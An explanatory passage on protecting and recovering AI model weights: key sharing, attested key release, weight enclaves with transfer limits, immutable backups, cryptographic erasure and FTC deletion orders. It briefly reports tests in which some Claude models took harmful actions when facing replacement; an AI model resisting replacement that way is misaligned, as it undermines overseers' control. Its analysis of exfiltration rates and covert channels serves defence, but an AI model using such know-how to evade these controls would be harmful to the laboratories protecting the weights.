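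A laboratory could not prepare for an emergency in the same way. Signatures can be made in advance without revealing the signing key, but decrypting weights in advance creates a readable copy that someone has to guard.

Unlike a backup key, the root key can also be replaced if it is lost, because a new key can sign new records but cannot decrypt an old backup. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the failure of every HSM. If the encrypted backup and enough share holders are available, staff rebuild the old key in a new device. Otherwise, they generate a new root key and publish its public half, which would disrupt the internet but would work.

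### Dividing files of many terabytes

Shamir's scheme is inefficient for the weights themselves, because each share is as large as the secret. Five shares of a 2 TB model would take up 10 TB.

Rabin's *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989) shows how to split a file into n pieces, each 1/k the size of the file, so that any k of them can rebuild it. In the simplest case, 2-of-3, the owner cuts the file into halves A and B and makes a third piece by adding them bit by bit. If B is lost, subtracting A from the third piece recovers it. The three pieces of a 2 TB file take up 3 TB in total, and the owner can lose any one of them.

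These pieces are not secret, because whoever has A can read half the file. In the scheme from Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), the owner encrypts the file, disperses the ciphertext by Rabin's method and divides only the key by Shamir's. In a 3-of-5 arrangement for a 2 TB model, each of the five holders receives 667 GB of ciphertext and a key share of about 32 bytes, for a total of 3.3 TB. Unlike with Shamir's method alone, secrecy depends on the cipher as well as on the number of shares stolen.

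For finished weights, several full copies of the ciphertext are probably simpler. They cost little to store at 2 TB each, and a restore needs only one working site. Dispersal is more useful for large archives. Five full copies of the 963 TB stored on the Solar Open cluster would take up 4,815 TB, while five dispersed pieces, any three of which can rebuild the archive, would take up 1,605 TB. Either way, the custodian should record a hash of every copy or piece, because one damaged piece can spoil the reconstruction.

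Different parties can hold the ciphertext and the key shares. Storage companies are good at keeping large files intact, and a small group of people is better at deciding when to decrypt them. If each custodian holds both, one burglary or fire can cause the loss of a piece of the file and a share of the key.

### Keys that only approved hardware can obtain

A laboratory can restrict a key to particular machines and software as well as to particular people. It does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that even the operating system cannot read. The TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software running in it by its hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how a TEE obtains the key to a model:

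1. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the software's hash and the public key.
3. The TEE sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
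6. The TEE decrypts the data key and then the weights.

Even an administrator with full control of the server cannot get a readable key by copying everything that passes through it. But if the laboratory retires a program because of a security flaw and leaves it on the list of approved software, an attacker can run that program and use the flaw to reach the weights. Restoring the key service from an old backup could put the program back on the list, so the service's access policy needs the same protection from rollback as a record of approved models.

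The key survives a fire that destroys the server if the laboratory kept it in a key service in another building. A replacement server can then attest to that service and obtain the key. However, the replacement may have newer hardware or firmware, and the service will reject an attestation that its policy does not cover. The laboratory should approve its spare machines in advance and test a restore on one of them.

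If a trusted execution environment (TEE) is destroyed, any key that existed only inside it is lost, along with the contents of every backup that depended on that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory. A power cut could then permanently erase any key that has no other copy.

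The laboratory can avoid this in two practical ways. A TEE at another site can attest to the original TEE and receive a copy of the key over an encrypted connection. Alternatively, the laboratory can wrap the data key twice, once for the TEE and once with a recovery key that custodians hold in shares. The recovery key works even if every TEE fails, but a large enough group of custodians can also use it to decrypt the weights on any computer, without attestation.

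For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for keys to be generated and stored inside a TEE. That seems hard to reconcile with people holding a recovery key, so copying keys between TEEs fits those levels better. However, the sites would probably use the same hardware, and a flaw or faulty update could affect both. A laboratory that relies entirely on this method accepts some risk of permanent loss in return for secrecy.

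### Weights in use are still readable

Encryption protects a backup while it is in storage, but a company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because chips multiply the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it is not yet fast enough for large models. The copies in the memory of the company's inference servers therefore stay readable, however well it encrypts its backups.

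*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes that weights remain encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator would then need physical protection against tampering wherever data is readable. Current chips don't meet this requirement. The draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor for part of their isolation, and that commercial designs do not attempt to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining operations that are each permitted on their own.

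Experts evidently regard this work as unfinished. Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing, which protects data in use with TEEs, fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

Unless a laboratory trains inside a TEE, training leaves the finished weights in unencrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying those files once the encrypted version is ready, because they would be easier to steal. A careful custodian would first restore the weights from the encrypted version using only the backup keys, then check that their hash matches that of the originals. Otherwise, the custodian might discover a mistake in the key procedure only after the last readable copy was gone.

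### Quantum computers and stored backups

A thief who steals an encrypted backup can keep it until the key leaks or someone finds a way to break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The danger lasts as long as the weights are worth having, which may be only a few years for a commercial model but much longer for one that could help someone do serious harm.

A large quantum computer would threaten RSA and elliptic-curve encryption far more than AES with a 256-bit key. AES is a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The best known general quantum attack on it is a faster search for the key. For a 256-bit key, this would reduce the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. RSA and elliptic-curve encryption are older forms of public-key encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private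 key to decrypt. A large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one.

The AES-256 encryption of a backup is therefore fairly safe, and the weak point is how the laboratory wraps or sends the data key. If it wraps the data key with an RSA public key and stores the result beside the ciphertext, a thief who takes both needs only to break RSA. The attestation procedure above has a similar weakness if it uses an older type of temporary key. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could later recover the data key and decrypt any stolen backup encrypted with it.

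Signatures are less urgent because someone who breaks a signature method in ten years could forge a manifest from then on, but breaking it would not let them read a backup stolen today.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised replacements for the older methods. ML-KEM protects keys in transit and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard for a quantum computer, so someone could still find a better attack.

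NIST published the two standards in 2024 and has since encouraged organisations to start moving to them. In March 2025 it selected HQC as a backup to ML-KEM in case someone finds a weakness in the lattice method ML-KEM uses. HQC is based on error-correcting codes instead.

For messages that lose their value within months, moving to the new standards is probably enough. A backup that has to stay secret for 20 years is harder to protect, because its owner cannot update a copy that a thief already has. Wrapping the data key again with a stronger method protects only against thieves who have not yet taken the old wrapped key. Storing wrapped keys apart from the ciphertext helps, because a thief who steals one does not automatically get the other.

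A laboratory can also avoid public-key encryption for its long-term backups by using an HSM to wrap data keys with AES-256 and having staff deliver the shares of the key-encryption key by hand. This method does not depend on RSA, elliptic curves or lattices, and Shamir's shares do not depend on any unproven assumption. If keys have to travel over a network, the laboratory can combine ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker has to break both.

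## Isolated sites, transfer limits and recovery time

Weights stay readable while in use, so to protect them a laboratory can put the machines that run the model in an isolated site and limit how fast data leaves it. But the limit applies to any large file, so it also delays the laboratory when it needs to copy those weights out to restore another site.

### The weight enclave

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, wants those laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the weights in weight enclaves. Each is an isolated part of a network that holds the weights and the few systems allowed to read them, such as those that train, run and study the model.

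The enclaves are inside a larger network where staff and AI agents do most other work. That network has no connection to the outside world, although encrypted links may join its sites in different cities. The draft adds stricter rules for the enclaves:

- Each enclave is in a single physical facility.
- No network link runs directly from one enclave to another.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.
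- Transfers too large for that limit travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

Because hardware enforces the transfer limit, it should hold even if an intruder gets past the other defences unnoticed. The limit's protection depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. To keep that output small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

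Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft includes availability among its goals. But it does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and a fire could destroy two enclaves in the same building.

### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is the file size divided by the transfer rate. The draft sets no threshold, so the rates in this table are only examples.

| Route out of the enclave | 1 TB (one byte per weight) | 2 TB (two bytes per weight) | 12 TB (full training state) |
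|---|---|---|---|
| Network at 63 KB/s | 6 months | 1 year | 6 years |
| Network at 1 MB/s | 12 days | 23 days | 139 days |
| Drives delivered in 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Network at 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.7 hours |

An outbound limit of 1 MB/s allows 250,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token. A thief would need 23 days to get a 2 TB model out at that rate, or longer if normal output used part of the limit.

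A laboratory that restored a lost enclave over the network from another would also wait 23 days. A faster connection at the damaged site would not help, because the limit applies to data leaving the surviving enclave. If three surviving enclaves each sent a third of the file, the restore would take just under eight days. A thief with access to all three could steal the model equally fast, so each extra enclave holding the model raises the total rate at which it can leak.

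A delay of 23 days protects the model only if someone notices the theft in time. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 security experts, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. At 1 MB/s, a thief who stayed undetected for 90 days could take 7.8 TB. Making a 2 TB theft take a year would require a limit of about 63 KB/s, or 16,000 tokens per second, which may be too low for a laboratory running many AI agents.

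The method suits a popular public service less well. A service that sent out 1 TB of text a day would need a limit of at least 11.6 MB/s, and a thief could take 2 TB in two days at that rate. Users would notice if stolen data crowded out their answers for that long. But if the limit left 10% spare for busy periods, a thief who used only the spare capacity could finish in about 20 days.

The transfer limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. IAPS warns that thieves could send weights through covert channels or the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines, as well as through the main network.

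During an outage, engineers might want to raise the limit to 10 Gbit/s for half an hour. If they can do that in software, an intruder may be able to do it too. An attacker could also cause the outage and wait for the engineers to raise the limit. A limit that can be changed only by replacing hardware on site is safer, but engineers can't raise it quickly enough for an urgent restore.

### Drives in place of a network

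A drive that delivers 2 TB in 24 hours averages 23 MB/s, 23 times the example limit. A larger load takes no longer to transport, so 12 TB delivered in the same time averages 139 MB/s. Copying at 1 GB/s adds about half an hour at each end for 2 TB and more than three hours at each end for 12 TB.

Moving backups onto drives also makes theft over the network easier to spot. If all large copies leave on drives, any large network transfer is suspicious.

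The drives are a large exception to the transfer limit. Encryption protects the weights if someone robs the courier, but not if an insider encrypts the drive with their own key. The machine that writes the drive should therefore get its key from a hardware security module and give staff no way to substitute another. The sender should keep the original until the receiving site has checked the hash, since a drive may arrive damaged or not at all.

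Drives work well for finished weights, which don't change, but less well for a training run. If a drive leaves every 24 hours and takes 24 hours to arrive, the newest checkpoint at the second site is between 24 and 48 hours old. Sending drives every six hours would only reduce the maximum to 30 hours, because each drive still spends a day in transit.

Training across several enclaves would be harder still. Meta's training replicas exchange updates at every step, too often for a courier to carry them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

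### Three ways to prepare a second site

A laboratory can prepare a second site in case it loses an enclave. It can run a standby enclave there with the model already loaded, or store an encrypted copy beside spare machines and decrypt it only when necessary. It can also keep the encrypted copy in a vault and send a drive to the spare machines after the loss.

In this invented example, the people who hold shares of the key need four hours to assemble. Loading and checking 2 TB takes an hour, and starting and testing the model takes another hour. The vault is an hour's drive from the first enclave and a day from the second site. The laboratory sends out a training checkpoint every 24 hours.

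| Design | Shortest RTO it could meet | RPO for finished weights | RPO for a training run | Readable targets before the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running standby enclave | Minutes | Zero, once the current version has arrived | 48 hours | 2 |
| Encrypted copy already at the second site | 6 hours | Zero, once the current version has arrived | 48 hours | 1 |
| Drive shipped on demand from a vault | 26 hours | Zero, once the current version is in the vault | 25 hours | 1 |

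The vault has the best recovery point for training because it is close to the first enclave and receives each checkpoint sooner. But it also has the slowest recovery, and a flood or earthquake might reach both sites.

The standby enclave is the only design that adds another target where an attacker could read the weights. With the earlier illustrative figures, it would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to almost 2%. If the first enclave has a 2% chance of destruction each year, the standby saves six hours of outage on average once every 50 years, or about seven minutes a year. Few laboratories should accept that tradeoff for a research model. The case for a standby is stronger if shorter failures are common or if people depend on the model in emergencies.

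An encrypted copy at the second site is probably the best choice for most laboratories, as long as they can obtain the key quickly. If the key holders needed two days to assemble, recovery would take 50 hours with either the stored copy or the shipped drive, because the drive would arrive before the key. An automatic key service could cut the six hours to about two, but an attacker might then obtain the key by faking a disaster.

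### What else a restore needs

The second site needs machines that can run the model. A server with eight B200 chips cannot hold a 2 TB model in memory, so the laboratory would need at least two of them, or a version of the weights stored at one byte per parameter, which it should also back up. If the second site has only a tenth as many servers as the first, the model will be running again within the RTO, but most requests may have to wait.

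The software has to match the spare machines. Under the SL5 draft, accelerators in an enclave run only signed code, and the manufacturer must sign their firmware. If the spare machines have newer chips, engineers may have to build, test and sign new software before the model can start. They cannot sign it if the only signing equipment was in the enclave that burned, so the laboratory should store signed releases for its spare hardware and keep a second way to sign.

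The spare machines also need the decryption key, so the laboratory must be able to recover it without the first site.

Buying replacement hardware after the disaster would be slow. Under the draft, laboratories are to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery and inspect critical hardware before first use, and someone with the highest clearance has to escort the manufacturer's technicians throughout a visit. A laboratory with an RTO of six hours therefore has to buy, inspect and install its spare machines in advance. It should also practise a full restore with the first site disconnected, because staff may otherwise overlook something that still depends on that site.

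### Controls that stop or erase

A control fails closed if it blocks activity when it breaks. This protects secrets but causes an outage. For example, an encryptor that fails closed stops all traffic, while one that fails open might send data unencrypted.

The SL5 draft requires at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. However, the link works only while both encryptors do. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single encryptor. If the first enclave has burned down and staff reach the standby over that link, they cannot use the standby while either encryptor is broken.

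A second pair of encryptors on a separate route would cut expected downtime to about two minutes a year if failures were independent. They may not be, because a faulty update from one supplier could stop its device on both routes. An attacker who cannot break the encryption could also try to crash the encryptors or cut their power. Thiergart and colleagues list redundancy for fail-closed encryptors as an open question.

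Some hardware erases its secrets when it detects tampering, a response called zeroization. The draft requires tamper protection for accelerators in weight enclaves and gives zeroization as one possible response. Zeroization could stop a thief who opens a chip to read the weights, but a saboteur could also trigger it on purpose with heat, vibration or a change in voltage.

The damage depends on what the device erases. Weights in an accelerator's memory are a working copy, which the laboratory can reload in an hour or two. If the device erases the key that proves its identity, the laboratory may have to replace the chip. If it erases the only copy of a backup key, the model may be gone for good. Tamper sensors should therefore erase only secrets that the laboratory can replace. The device could respond to a weak signal, such as a brief vibration, by locking until staff have inspected it, and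 erase its secrets only when there are clear signs of an intrusion. No single alarm should be able to erase both the primary site and its standby.

Attackers may also cause an outage to exploit the restore that follows. During the restore, drives are in transit, key holders are gathered in one place, and tired staff are under pressure to skip checks.

### Anthropic's transfer limits

Anthropic has published more about limits on outbound data than about most of its other defences for weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold model weights, and calls them more unusual and experimental than the other controls it had introduced. Setting the limits forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expected to eventually lower them enough to make it very difficult for an intruder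 to remove the weights before being detected.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed more modestly that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It did not claim to stop state attackers who specifically target the company, or insiders with continuing access to the weights. Another control described in the report blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. This should prevent many careless copies, but it also means any cloud backup site must be inside the perimeter.

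The limits were still among ten listed controls in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the controls from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the transfer limits have a known weakness. These accounts also do not give a transfer rate, which outsiders would need to calculate how long a theft or a network restore would take.

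Anthropic regards transfer limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with a few limited remote connections, and measure the effect on productivity. In May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, though it had given little attention to physical security. It planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future (Anthropic, 2026).

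### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of isolation. It proposes SL5 facilities built only to run trained models, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. Anthropic's doubts concerned its key workflows more broadly, including research that needs frequent software changes. A site that runs trained models on fixed software is easier to isolate.

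The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. According to RAND's summary, the design ensures the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, algorithms and inference data. RAND does not promise availability in the summary, and it acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use.

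Each of these constraints could delay a recovery. Weights that enter through a diode cannot leave through it, so the site could not send its copy that way to repair a damaged copy elsewhere. The sender also gets no confirmation through the diode that the file arrived intact, so receiving staff have to check it and, if necessary, request another copy by some other means. Fixed software may not run on replacement hardware, and restricted access slows repairs.

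RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, where an outage could be especially harmful. An emergency service that relied on one would need a backup to use until the centre recovered. This could be a second centre already running, which would create another readable copy of the weights, or a less capable model elsewhere.

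## Keeping and deleting backup copies

Some attackers want to destroy a laboratory's models rather than steal them. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, often attack the backups first, because a victim who can restore the files has little reason to pay. The best defence is a backup that nobody, including the laboratory's own administrators, can alter or delete.

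A laboratory sometimes has to destroy every copy of a model. It may have trained the model on data it had no right to use, or discovered that the model could help someone build a weapon. If nobody can delete a backup, the laboratory can't fully destroy the model.

### Storage that nobody can change

Immutable storage accepts new files but rejects every command to overwrite or delete them until a set date, which the backup software attaches when it writes each file. On some cloud services, a few privileged users can lift this lock early. A stricter setting stops even the account's owner from lifting it, so a saboteur gains little from stealing the owner's password. The lock does not stop a thief from reading the file or a fire from destroying the disk.

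The lock on deleting backups should last longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. Suppose an intruder gets in at the start of January and the laboratory finds out in April. With a 30-day lock, every backup made before the break-in could have been deleted from early February on. A one-year lock would have protected those made in the months just before the break-in, but it would also keep a model in storage for up to a year after it is withdrawn.

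### Official guidance that asks for both

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies for organisations that run AI systems someone else developed, which includes many of a laboratory's partners. It recommends immutable backup storage so that nobody can change any stored object, "especially log data". It next recommends "irretrievable deletion" of components such as models and cryptographic keys at the end of any process that exposes them. It does not explain how to apply both recommendations to the same model.

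The two recommendations often don't conflict, because they apply to different files. A laboratory can lock its logs for years and delete a test restore the same afternoon. It can also follow both recommendations for a single file if the lock expires before the file has to be deleted. With a 90-day deletion deadline, for example, a 60-day lock would work but a one-year lock would not.

For longer locks, the laboratory can make the encrypted file immutable and keep the key deletable. This fits the agencies' advice to archive an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof place, with the key in a separate vault or HSM. If the laboratory destroys the key, the locked file remains but nobody can read it. This fails if the locked copy was never encrypted, or if someone also put the key in immutable storage.

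Encrypting the backups gives a saboteur a new target, since destroying the key would make every backup encrypted with it unreadable. A waiting period reduces this danger. Amazon's key service, for example, waits at least seven days before deleting a key, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time. A laboratory could disable the key of a dangerous model at once, alert several people, and destroy the key 30 days later if none of them objects.

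### Destroying the key instead of the tapes

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) proposed it for computer users whose deleted files survived on backup tapes. Many institutions made a full backup every month and kept the tapes forever, some off site. To remove one file, an operator had to load every tape, and might miss one. The proposed system encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape, and destroys the key when the user wants to delete the file.

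Each key also has a lifetime. In one example, someone writing a document sets the lifetime to a month and tells the system to keep 12 expired keys. Every month the system makes a new key and erases the oldest, so backups more than a year old become unreadable without anyone handling the tapes.

A laboratory could encrypt each model, and each week's checkpoints from a training run, with a separate key. Destroying one key would then erase that model, or that week's checkpoints, from every backup. With a single key for the whole archive, the laboratory could not erase one model this way without losing the rest.

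The keys need a backup too, but an ordinary backup would preserve keys the user wanted to delete. Boneh and Lipton put all the keys in one file and encrypt it with a master key, which the system replaces at every backup and never writes to tape. The operator copies the new master key onto paper or a floppy disk and destroys the old one. Old tapes still hold earlier versions of the key file, but nobody can decrypt those versions. Because the master key changes only at the next backup, a deletion may take up to 24 hours to become final at a site with daily backups.

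Tim May objected to this in October 1996, in an email discussion titled *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*. He argued that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another, and that internet providers would probably keep backups of the disk with the keys. He was right that the problem moves, but copies of a 32-byte key are easier to control than copies of a 2 TB model.

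Perlman (2005) took up the same difficulty in *The Ephemerizer*. *File System Design with Assured Delete*, also by Perlman, proposed leaving short-lived keys with an outside service that needs only minimal trust. Boneh and Lipton had suggested a similar scheme in which several servers each hold part of what a site needs to recover its master key. The site then depends on enough of those servers keeping their current keys and destroying their old ones.

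Boneh and Lipton also describe a way to store fewer keys, using a function f that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Each new key comes from the one before:

K₂ = f(K₁), K₃ = f(K₂), and so on

The system stores only the oldest key it still needs and calculates the later ones. To erase January's backup, it replaces that backup's key, K₁, with the next one, K₂, from which nobody can calculate K₁. But anyone who copied K₁ in January can calculate every later key. A laboratory has few enough keys to generate each one independently, which avoids that risk.

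### What defeats cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure fails if any copy of the key survives, or if anyone has a copy of the weights that needs no key.

| What survives | Why someone can still read the model | What the laboratory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A backup of the key service or HSM | Restoring it brings the key back | Destroy that backup, or the key that protects it |
| Enough custodians' shares | The custodians can rebuild the key | Make sure too few shares remain |
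| A second wrapped copy of the data key | A different key-encryption key opens it | Destroy both key-encryption keys |
| Readable weights on a server, a test system or in a crash dump | They need no key | Find and erase each one |
| Readable weights that a thief has taken | The thief controls them | Nothing will work |

To erase a key held under a k-of-n threshold scheme, the custodians have to destroy at least n − k + 1 shares, which is three for a 3-of-5 key. Suppose all five custodians try to destroy theirs, and each has a 5% chance of leaving a copy behind, perhaps in a backup of a home computer. The chance that three or more shares survive, enough to recover the key, is 0.12%. For a 2-of-3 key, the chance that two or more survive is 0.73%.

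Erasing the key helps if a thief has taken the encrypted file but not the key, because the laboratory can no longer leak it. The thief would then have to break the cipher to read the file.

Unencrypted copies are probably the most common problem. In the first version of Boneh and Lipton's system, a file lost its protection when a user moved or copied it, and the next backup stored it unencrypted. A researcher who copies weights out of a guarded store for an experiment can cause the same failure.

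### What NIST accepts as evidence

NIST revised its advice on erasing storage in September 2025. According to its notice for *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new edition covers more types of key and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device. NIST's public draft from July 2025 tells organisations to consider cryptographic erasure under conditions that include these:

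- They encrypted all the data before storing it.
- They know where the device keeps the keys and can erase those places.
- They erase every copy of the keys that encrypted the data.

The draft warns against trusting cryptographic erasure when someone has backed up the device or left its keys with a third party, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those keys were kept. This warning will usually apply to model backups, because careful laboratories back up their keys. However, NIST notes that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical disks.

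Overwriting a file can leave some of its data behind, because the user can't reach all of a drive's physical space. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. Old data can remain in the other 124 GB. That would be about 6% of a 2 TB model, which is too little to run the model, but many such drives together might hold more of it.

NIST separates verification, which establishes that the erasing tool finished without errors, from validation, which is a judgement that the data is beyond recovery. The organisation then completes a certificate with the device's serial number, the method and tool, and the name and signature of whoever checked the work. NIST makes it optional to record the location of backups on the certificate, but this should be compulsory for model weights.

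Cryptographic erasure is awkward to verify because destroying the key does not change the encrypted file. An inspector cannot tell from the disk whether the key still exists, so the evidence has to come from the systems and people that held it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used significantly inside the company from then on. It does not cover every checkpoint, so Anthropic can still delete most of the files that training produces.

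Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Keeping the weights lets the company make an old model available again. Storing them is cheap compared with serving many models to the public, and Anthropic says the cost of serving grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

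The November announcement listed no exceptions. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the promise in its constitution for Claude models, with an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also said it would try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceased to exist. Anthropic has not published what else would count as extreme, or whether a model that proved too dangerous to store would qualify. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

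Comparable promises seem to be rare. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, though others may well keep old weights without promising to. The blog post *Model weight preservation* welcomes the precedent but doubts that storing weights does much directly for a model's welfare. Even if it does not, research and users' interests would still be reasons to keep them.

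### Keeping a model for decades

Long retention gives thieves more time. At the earlier illustrative leak rate of 1% a year, a copy has an 18% chance of leaking within 20 years. If encryption and isolation cut the rate to 0.05% a year, the chance falls to 1%. Long retention also makes the archive larger. A laboratory that retires three models a year will have 60 in storage after 20 years, and one successful theft could take them all.

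A retired model has no customers waiting for it, so its recovery time objective can be a month instead of an hour, which allows much stricter protection. The laboratory can keep encrypted drives in two vaults with no network connection and require the key holders to meet in person before anyone decrypts them. If someone requests a restore under false pretences, the delay gives others time to notice. The laboratory can also remove the model from its inference servers, which hold most of the readable copies.

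Over such a long period, loss may become more likely than theft. With a 3-of-5 key, yearly checks and the earlier rates, the chance of losing the key within 20 years is about 2.3%. Drives also wear out, so staff should regularly compare each encrypted file with its recorded hash, which they can do without decrypting it. They need to keep the software that runs the model as well, or future engineers may recover the weights but be unable to use them.

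### Orders to delete models

The FTC, the US regulator that brought the Uber case, has ordered several companies to delete models built on data they should not have collected or used. An early case involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated even partly from that data.

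In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had trained face recognition models on its users' pictures. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. According to Mintz, Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

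Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, had used face recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, again with a sworn statement. Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify the outside companies that had received the images or models, tell them to delete their copies, and demand written confirmation.

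Neither deletion clause mentions backups. A company would struggle to argue that a copy on a backup tape is not a model, so it is safest to read both orders as covering backups. But the clauses do not specify whether destroying an encryption key counts as destroying a model, or what a company should do if its storage system blocks deletion until after the deadline. A laboratory in that position should ask the regulator before relying on cryptographic erasure.

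The phrase "in whole or in part" could apply broadly in an AI laboratory. If the laboratory has to delete one model, it probably also has to delete any version that engineers trained further from that model's weights, along with that version's backups. A laboratory that gives each model its own key therefore also needs a record of which models came from which.

The FTC has used the remedy against other companies. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe a 2022 settlement over a Weight Watchers service that had collected children's data, and Locke Lord (2024) describes orders against X-Mode, which collected location data, and Avast, which collected browsing data. All these cases concerned consumer data, and none involved a frontier language model. The FTC may be moving away from the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC Commissioner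 Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

### When a court needs the evidence

A model that one authority wants destroyed may be evidence in another case. In US courts, a party generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers tell staff to stop deleting the material, an instruction called a legal hold.

Everalbum's order let the company keep material that a court or another law required it to keep, but the company had to describe that material to the FTC and name the legal duty. Once the duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and make a further sworn statement. For example, if the 90-day deadline under such an order falls on 30 May, but a lawsuit requires the company to keep the model until 10 September of the following year, the company has until 10 October of that year to destroy it. Rite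 Aid's order simply requires deletion "unless prohibited by law".

A legal hold can conflict with automatic deletion. Boneh and Lipton suggested that an institution might revoke all tapes more than three years old to prevent lawsuits over old data. But doing so could destroy evidence if the institution already expects a lawsuit. A laboratory whose keys expire automatically therefore needs a way to suspend expiry for particular models. NIST advises checking record-retention rules before erasing anything.

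A legal hold need not cover every copy. With the court's agreement, a laboratory might keep one encrypted copy in a vault, give an outside lawyer some of the key shares, and delete the other copies. This would preserve the evidence and make the model much harder to steal or use.

### Why a laboratory's records cannot prove deletion

A record of deletion shows that someone deleted a particular copy. To prove that no copy remains, a laboratory would also have to show that its list of copies is complete, and checking the list would not reveal a copy that nobody recorded. Similarly, NIST notes that if an organisation has not tracked its storage devices from the beginning, its certificates show only that it erased specific devices.

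The more copies of a model a laboratory has to delete, the more likely it is to miss one. Suppose it has 40 readable copies and an independent 1% chance of overlooking each. The chance that it misses at least one is about 33%. An executive could then swear in good faith that the model is gone and be wrong. A dishonest laboratory could also keep a copy deliberately and produce the same records.

Outside evidence can reduce doubt about deletion. The FTC's order against Everalbum allowed the agency to demand records for inspection and interview consenting staff. A cloud company can supply its own logs of who copied a file, although logs that start too late or expire too soon leave gaps. Immutable storage suits these logs because they can be kept after the model is deleted without preserving any of its weights.

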